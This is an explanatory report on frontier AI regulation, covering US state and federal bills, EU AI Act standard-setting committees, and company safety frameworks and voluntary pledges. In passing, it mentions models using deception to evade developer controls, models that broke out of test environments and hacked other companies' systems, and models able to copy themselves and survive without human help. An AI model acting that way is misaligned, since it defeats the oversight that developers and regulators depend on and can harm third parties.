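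Meanwhile, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured published safety information, third-party assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It found compute the most attractive of the simple cost-based thresholds, preferably combined with other measures. It considered thresholds based on general company features, such as size, mostly undesirable.

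### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The next state bills shifted their focus from liability to transparency, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed partly to the controversy over SB 1047. It found this shift in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, all of which would require large developers to publish their safety and security plans.

Wiener's July 2025 draft of SB 53 still required yearly independent audits, but only from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement in September. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

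New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards, as New York governors can do. The table compares the two versions of the act with the Californian bills.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE after the governor's amendments |
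|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Financial threshold | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Training costs over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
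| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Highest main penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

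Governor Hochul's amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the heavier duties in California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is stricter than California's.

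SB 53 is also stricter than its low fines suggest. California can fine a company for failing to publish its framework or report an incident even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 tied its main penalties to harm or an imminent threat. The effect of this change depends on what the state does with the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that Cuéllar co-wrote, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have consequences well beyond the state.

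### Drift, learning and a later tightening

Between 2024 and 2025, the bills moved toward what developers had asked for. California dropped liability and the power to block a release, and New York dropped its ban. Supporters of the new laws could argue that legislators had learned from the veto and the experts that transparency should come first.

Legislators departed from the expert report in two places, which offers a way to test this. They dropped the audits, although the experts favoured third-party assessment, and they added a revenue threshold, although the experts advised against thresholds based on general features of a company. Both changes reduced what developers had to do, which learning from the report does not explain. However, the revenue threshold did little for the large companies that had opposed SB 1047. It mostly helps smaller companies, including a well-funded start-up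 that trains a very capable model before it has many customers.

Illinois partly reversed the trend. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California legislators had proposed requiring audits from 2026, then moved the start date to 2030, and finally dropped the requirement.

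The earlier weakening may have made it easier for Illinois to require audits. Once California and New York had made published frameworks normal, auditors had a document to check a company against. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing such frameworks. But Illinois acted after Anthropic had announced what Mythos Preview could do, so legislators there may have voted for audits because they saw more danger.

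### Overriding state law as industry's outside option

A company that dislikes a state's terms can ask Congress to cancel, or preempt, them. The effect on bargaining within the state depends on which laws Congress would cancel. In the earlier example, the parties have equal costs, a law of stringency 8 has an even chance of passing, and they agree on 4. Suppose there is also an even chance that Congress will cancel whatever law results. The agreement stays at 4 because the threat applies equally to a compromise and to the strict bill, although any state law is now worth half as much. If the same threat applies only to strict laws, the strict bill has a one-in-four chance of both passing and surviving, and the parties agree on 2.

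In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and a Senate committee rewrote it so that states would have to comply to receive certain broadband funds, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and days later Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which she presented as sharing a standard with California's law. That might have made the act easier to defend, but the timing alone does not show that the order led her to weaken it.

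State legislation also put pressure on Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said it was probably no coincidence that the draft came so soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could extend to all three state frontier laws. Those are mainly disclosure laws, so even a state that imposed only light requirements could not have been sure of keeping its law.

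The draft's rules were stricter than the states' in some places and looser in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident, and that it would have required developers to report some incidents that had harmed nobody. But the draft exempted all developers with revenue of $50 million or less, and it left out incidents in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but worse than nothing as written, because it would override so many state laws.

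Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override of state law. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits and incident reporting among the bill's requirements. In exchange for a limited override, developers would therefore have accepted a federal version of the audits that California had dropped.

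Anthropic proposed different terms in a draft bill that it had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico obtained in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. The draft would override some state laws. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

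Those figures match SB 53's, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's draft would use them to set the minimum danger at which the government may act. The word "imminent" raises that minimum further. A regulator would find it hard to show that a harm is imminent before a model's release, when only the developer and a few evaluators have used it. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had openly advocated the same policies since June and called them sensible.

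### Who would set the thresholds under the federal bills

By December 2026, the proposals had moved well away from Anthropic's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Who would decide what is safe enough | Status in early December 2026 |
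|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Revised bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, which would have to approve each advanced model before release | Introduced on 3 December |
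| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators placed inside companies | The government, through safety standards that models must meet | Discussion draft released on 2 December |

The revised FRONTIER Act would give developers the most freedom to keep their own thresholds, because no federal standard would replace them. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need the regulator's approval no matter how well a model did by their own measures.

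The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, reviving a version of the liability that the states had abandoned. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. That wording could still let a company propose its own limits, as the Code of Practice does, and CAISI would decide whether to accept them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

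In eighteen months, the leading proposals in Congress went from cancelling state AI rules for ten years to leaving stricter ones in place. A federal override became a much less attractive alternative to state law for companies, and the bargaining models would predict stricter agreements as a result. But the same events that alarmed legislators may have changed both the override and the safety rules. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to the Mythos announcement in April 2026, and Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

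None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, and a Senate bill from Mark Warner stalled on 29 September. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the next one.

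## Who sits on the standards committees, and what difference it makes

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must reduce risk until what remains is "acceptable", but the Act does not define that level. Legislators left such details to technical standards, which committees write outside parliament, mostly in meetings closed to the public.

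These standards are voluntary, but following one brings a legal advantage. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers also assess most high-risk systems themselves, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out, so a provider that follows a standard checks its own product against it.

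Marcelin (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, notes in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity. The Code of Practice, the Commission's stopgap for general-purpose models, therefore does not carry it, although CSET said it did.

### From request to Official Journal

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI Act's standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose standards go through these steps:

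1. The Commission requests a standard. It sent its first request for AI in May 2023 and a revised one in June 2025.
2. A working group drafts the text. National bodies appoint its members, but in the group they speak for themselves and their employers.
3. The national bodies open the draft to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation coordinates.
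4. The working group goes through the comments and decides what to do about each.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote, in which larger countries count for more, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the result.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the law and cites it if satisfied. Parliament and the member states can still object.

The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, works in a similar way, but each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of those voting support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. European standards bodies often adopt the resulting standards. By the end of 2023, CEN had adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC had adopted 81% of its standards from IEC.

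At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, staff write a draft, collect comments and decide what to change, without a vote. Before NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, more than 240 organisations sent it about 400 sets of comments on the drafts. The framework is voluntary. The American seat at ISO belongs to a private body, ANSI, not to NIST.

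### What consensus rewards

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important interest, after an effort to reconcile the arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. A member who objects once and then misses three meetings has hardly sustained the objection, but a company that pays someone to attend every meeting and comment on every draft can keep an issue open until the group deals with it.

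Staff time also matters at the start of drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often begins with an empty page and an open call for text. A company with an internal policy can submit it and frame the discussion. A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described hearing much the same opinion from people from seven countries, and later realising that they all had the same line manager.

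In *Setting International Standards* (2003) and *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe used surveys of American and European companies to study who gets their way at ISO and IEC. European countries usually have one national body that gathers domestic views and passes them on early. American standard-setting is split among many competing organisations, so American firms tended to learn of proposals late and had less influence than the size of their market would suggest. The largest AI companies can get round this by joining European bodies through their subsidiaries, which smaller American firms mostly can't do.

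Consensus also slows down when more money is at stake. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe examined the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. He compared its standards with its publications that set no standard, and linked the slowdown to conflict over who would gain from the standards, which can delay agreement even when nobody stalls on purpose.

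### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. For its January 2025 count, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others identified as members in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for American corporations, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

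It also counted members of national committees, using lists that a few national bodies publish. These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count and arguably matter more, since the national bodies cast the votes.

| Committee | People | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, from online profiles | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
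| France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not stated | Fewer groups than Philips has branches on the list |

The JTC 21 sample is incomplete, as the Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the sample missed 57 people, and companies and consultancies could have made up between 39% and 68% of the members, depending on who those people were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but the sample may over-represent consultants who sell AI expertise, because they have more to gain from advertising their committee work than civil servants do.

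In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, however, the European Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission did not give the response rate. A year earlier, it had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

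The two counts may be compatible. In the LinkedIn sample, only 38% worked directly for companies, so the other 62% are outside industry if the consultants count as independents. Much of the disagreement may be about whom the consultants represent, and they do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

Four organisations, representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses, have a legal right to take part but no vote. The EU pays for some of their work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives about €366,000 a year on average for all its work on standards, including AI. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Most experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted saw "prohibitive barriers" to meaningful participation by civil society.

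These groups still have some power. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

Counting committee members does not show how much each one does. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Counting industry members together also hides their different interests, since a testing company such as DEKRA may profit from strict requirements that a software company would have to pay for. A headcount also doesn't show whose arguments changed the text. Researchers could trace changes to the Code of Practice through its published drafts, but JTC 21's working drafts are confidential. The best evidence of influence comes from the few disputes that have become public.

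### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known standard began in SC 42, where industry's position is stronger. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee in early 2025, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. People active in both committees said SC 42 consisted almost entirely of big technology companies, but there are no recent official figures to check this against.

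In 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Its editor, a Microsoft employee, was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. An anonymous member of both committees said that large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for the AI Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system.

Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act. In the Act, risk means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but in 42001 it means risk to the organisation, which could let a company weigh harm to people against its own opportunities and profit. JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own project and go through the text of 42001 line by line, keeping what it could. The Commission separately ruled 42001 unsuitable. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC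 21 also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

The European replacement, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

This outcome goes against Manzini and Mariotti's model, in which the firm most hostile to controls largely determines the result. The companies had the numbers, the existing text and the editor on their side, but still did not get the standard they wanted. The most likely reason is that the Commission makes the final decision on whether to cite a standard. Without that citation, a standard would have given companies no presumption of conformity, so they had little to gain by holding out for one the Commission would reject.

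SC 42 has no regulator at the end of its process. The same anonymous expert said that lobbying there often kept standards limited to recommendations, which cost companies less than requirements. This account fits the model better, but it comes from one person.

### Process without a limit

None of the three bodies appears to have set a limit on catastrophic risk from frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so JTC 21 had no opportunity to set one. JTC 21's current work covers high-risk systems, and the Ada Lovelace Institute described the committee's standards as oriented toward procedure and documentation. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder".

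A process standard for biased data, for example, might require a company to run a series of checks and record the results. Shrishak warned that a company could complete every step without removing the harm.

Under ISO's general approach to risk management, each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. NIST says its AI framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, but NIST's framework does not specify a maximum acceptable risk.

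A committee's lack of knowledge, as well as lobbying, can affect what it standardises. The mathematician James Davenport leads a JTC 21 working group on data. The AI Act allows providers to process sensitive personal data to correct bias if this is "strictly necessary". Davenport explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the group had not standardised this provision, partly because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and partly because nobody had done so before and the committee lacked the knowledge. He said help would be welcome. A committee asked to define an acceptable chance of a catastrophe would face a much harder version of this problem.

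The Commission wants harmonised standards to do more than set out procedures. Its checklist calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence. When officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, one of their main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, will matter most, because JTC 21 could use it either to specify what makes a risk acceptable or to leave that decision to the provider. The standard was still in development when Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 more under way.

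### Expertise and secrecy

The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that turning legal duties into specifications requires technical experts, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This is a reasonable defence, because outsiders who have never tested a large system may well write a standard that engineers cannot apply, which would protect nobody.

Technical expertise is a less convincing reason for industry to sit on standards committees when the standards involve value judgements. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, have argued that the European process works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of safety but has serious shortcomings on fundamental rights, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.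 Thresholds for frontier models would raise the same difficulty. A developer's engineers may know best how to measure whether a model can attack a power grid, but that gives them no special authority on how much risk of such an attack the public should accept.

The secrecy is harder to justify on grounds of expertise. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle and pointed to the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which restricts participants from revealing who else took part. The Commission later argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers from the committee. The second argument is not a reason to withhold a list of members and their employers.

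Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who decided on 25 November 2026 that the Commission had not acted improperly. She found the Commission's review of standards meaningful but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

### How late standards changed the law

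CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August. The argument over 42001 alone had delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up their work on standards. If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can now skip the formal vote and defer comments to the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). ETUC reported that they also handed some drafting to small groups of experts who were already active. These changes favour those who took part from the start. A consumer group that first sees a draft at the public enquiry may have to wait for the second edition to get a change, while companies can rely on the first edition once the Commission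 has cited it.

The measures came too late to prevent a delay. Marcelin notes that legislators cited the missing standards as one reason when they postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months in 2026.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. They offered no direct proof, and Simcoe's research suggests that high stakes alone can cause such delays. But the postponement changed the incentives. While the law had a fixed start date, companies without a standard faced legal uncertainty, which gave them a reason to settle. Once they could expect legislators to move the date, they had less to lose by failing to agree. In the bargaining model, this lowers c_D, the developer's loss if talks fail, and leads to a weaker agreement.

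As a fallback, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. In October it proposed clearer deadlines for all the standards it requests and clearer rules on using common specifications, aiming to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal would make the fallback more credible only if committees believe the Commission has the staff and the will to use it.

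## Voluntary pledges and the thresholds companies wrote under them

Developers wrote their own thresholds while the standards committees were still drafting. They did so under voluntary pledges, which began at the White House in July 2023 and first mentioned thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Legislatures don't vote on these pledges and regulators don't approve them, so companies have had more freedom over these thresholds than over any others.

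### The White House pledges

In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated material, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with major problems. None of these eight commitments set a threshold, so a company could meet them all and still release a model regardless of what its tests found.

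Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 52% in the first version of the study and 54% in the published version. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, so the other five averaged about 54% on it.

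These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret to avoid helping thieves gets a zero. A company can also earn points for describing a practice well even if it doesn't follow it well.

Outsiders had few other ways to check the companies' progress. For its review, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, gathered what companies had published and emailed them to ask for a statement on their progress. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that no binding American rule ensured that companies would follow through. Several people interviewed for the article still thought the pledges were a good first step because they were quicker than legislation and gave policymakers a prototype.

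### What companies promised in Seoul

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies that agreed to the commitments, including the main American developers, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and South Korea's Samsung and Naver. The text repeats the eight White House practices with small changes and adds thresholds. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

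The wording does not specify who does the deeming. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* took it to be each company, the natural reading because each company writes its own framework.

The pledge is stricter about what happens next. If a company cannot keep risk below its own threshold, it promises not to develop or release the model at all, and there is no exception for what rivals are doing. But signatories may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. The other clauses also give them a good deal of room:

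| Subject | Wording | What a company could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the thresholds | They "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate" | Choose whom it trusts, and leave out its government if it sees no need |
| Outside review | The company explains "how, if at all," outsiders are involved | Explain that nobody outside is involved |
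| Publication | Public, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree | Withhold details after weighing the public interest itself |
| Measurement | "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" | Make the assessment itself |

Civil society appears by name only in the clause with "if at all". Academics and the public are in the same position.

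Records of the summit are a poor guide to who shaped this wording. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) reported that representatives of 20 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations attended, along with companies, academic institutes and civil society groups, but attendance does not show who helped draft the documents. The commitments name two governments and 16 companies, but no civil society group. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

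According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations made a separate promise in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Shared thresholds would have given outsiders a standard to compare the companies' own thresholds with.

### Paris, New Delhi and the missing shared line

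Raman and colleagues record that in January 2025 The Future Society, a policy organisation, and its partners urged the Paris summit to supplement the companies' pledges with concrete thresholds. The summit's declaration, in February 2025, was about inclusive and sustainable AI and contained no thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. At the New Delhi summit a year later, companies made new voluntary commitments, but these didn't address when a company should stop. The companies agreed to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, which may be useful.

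Governments therefore still had not kept their half of the Seoul promise, and companies had only partly kept theirs. Companies evidently found it much easier to publish a framework by the deadline than to fill it with limits that an outsider could check. The 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

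### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Three frameworks have been through enough versions to compare. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic built its policy on if-then commitments, under which it would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarizes the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels".

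After a year, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests the policy specified without changing the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety buffer. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and nobody outside the company would have known of them if it had not disclosed them.

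Anthropic then relaxed those rules. The second version, in October 2024, allowed six months between tests instead of three and replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates. The changes could show a company weakening its rules after a lapse, as critics would expect, or fixing a badly drafted first version. A model able to copy itself and survive without human help would now trigger only more testing, rather than stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had feared. The new version also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

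Anthropic followed with two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state build weapons, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching it. In May, it stopped requiring its third level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. Also that month, it put the third level of safeguards into effect for the first time.

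Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went much further, separating what the company would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations, which are stricter, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

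- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, so crossing a threshold did not prompt them to act, as Anthropic had hoped.
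- **Cost and feasibility.** One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on balance preferred honesty about these constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

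### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic argues that one developer's pause may not make the world safer. If one developer stopped and others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do research on the most capable models. Anthropic adds in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unconditional promise before a careless rival had put it in that position.

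Three commitments that depend on competitors replaced it. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

1. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly nobody else will soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if it has to.
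3. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but need not delay.

None of these commitments covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation the argument is about. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The second commitment resembles the conditional pledges in the model by Han and colleagues, but developers in that model could see who had signed and punish anyone who cheated. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and nobody can slow it down if it judges wrongly.

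A footnote in the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic made this exception part of the policy's structure and added some procedural checks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must also explain how the company compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

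The new structure is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to withhold any model whose risk exceeds the company's threshold. Anthropic could reply that signatories may revise their approach openly, and that the Seoul text lets them define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", which might include what rivals do. If that is right, the strictest clause agreed in Seoul binds a company only until it rewrites its framework.

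### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's (2023) framework graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower. The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels, dropped the threshold for persuasion, and covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

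The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that the two lower levels were arguably non-functional, since any decent model was already at least Medium. He still regretted losing them, because a full scale had helped people think about how capable different models were. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds, a gap with more practical importance.

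The 2025 version also has a clause on rivals, reported in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's, which prevents a full race to the bottom but ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful competitor.

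OpenAI still sets a limit on harmful manipulation, but in a document separate from its voluntary framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four risks that signatories of the EU Code of Practice must always assess, including manipulation. The match with the Code suggests that regulation brought back a category that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in a separate compliance framework.

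Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The February 2025 version described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. Either company could have justified its change by saying it had learned more about the risk.

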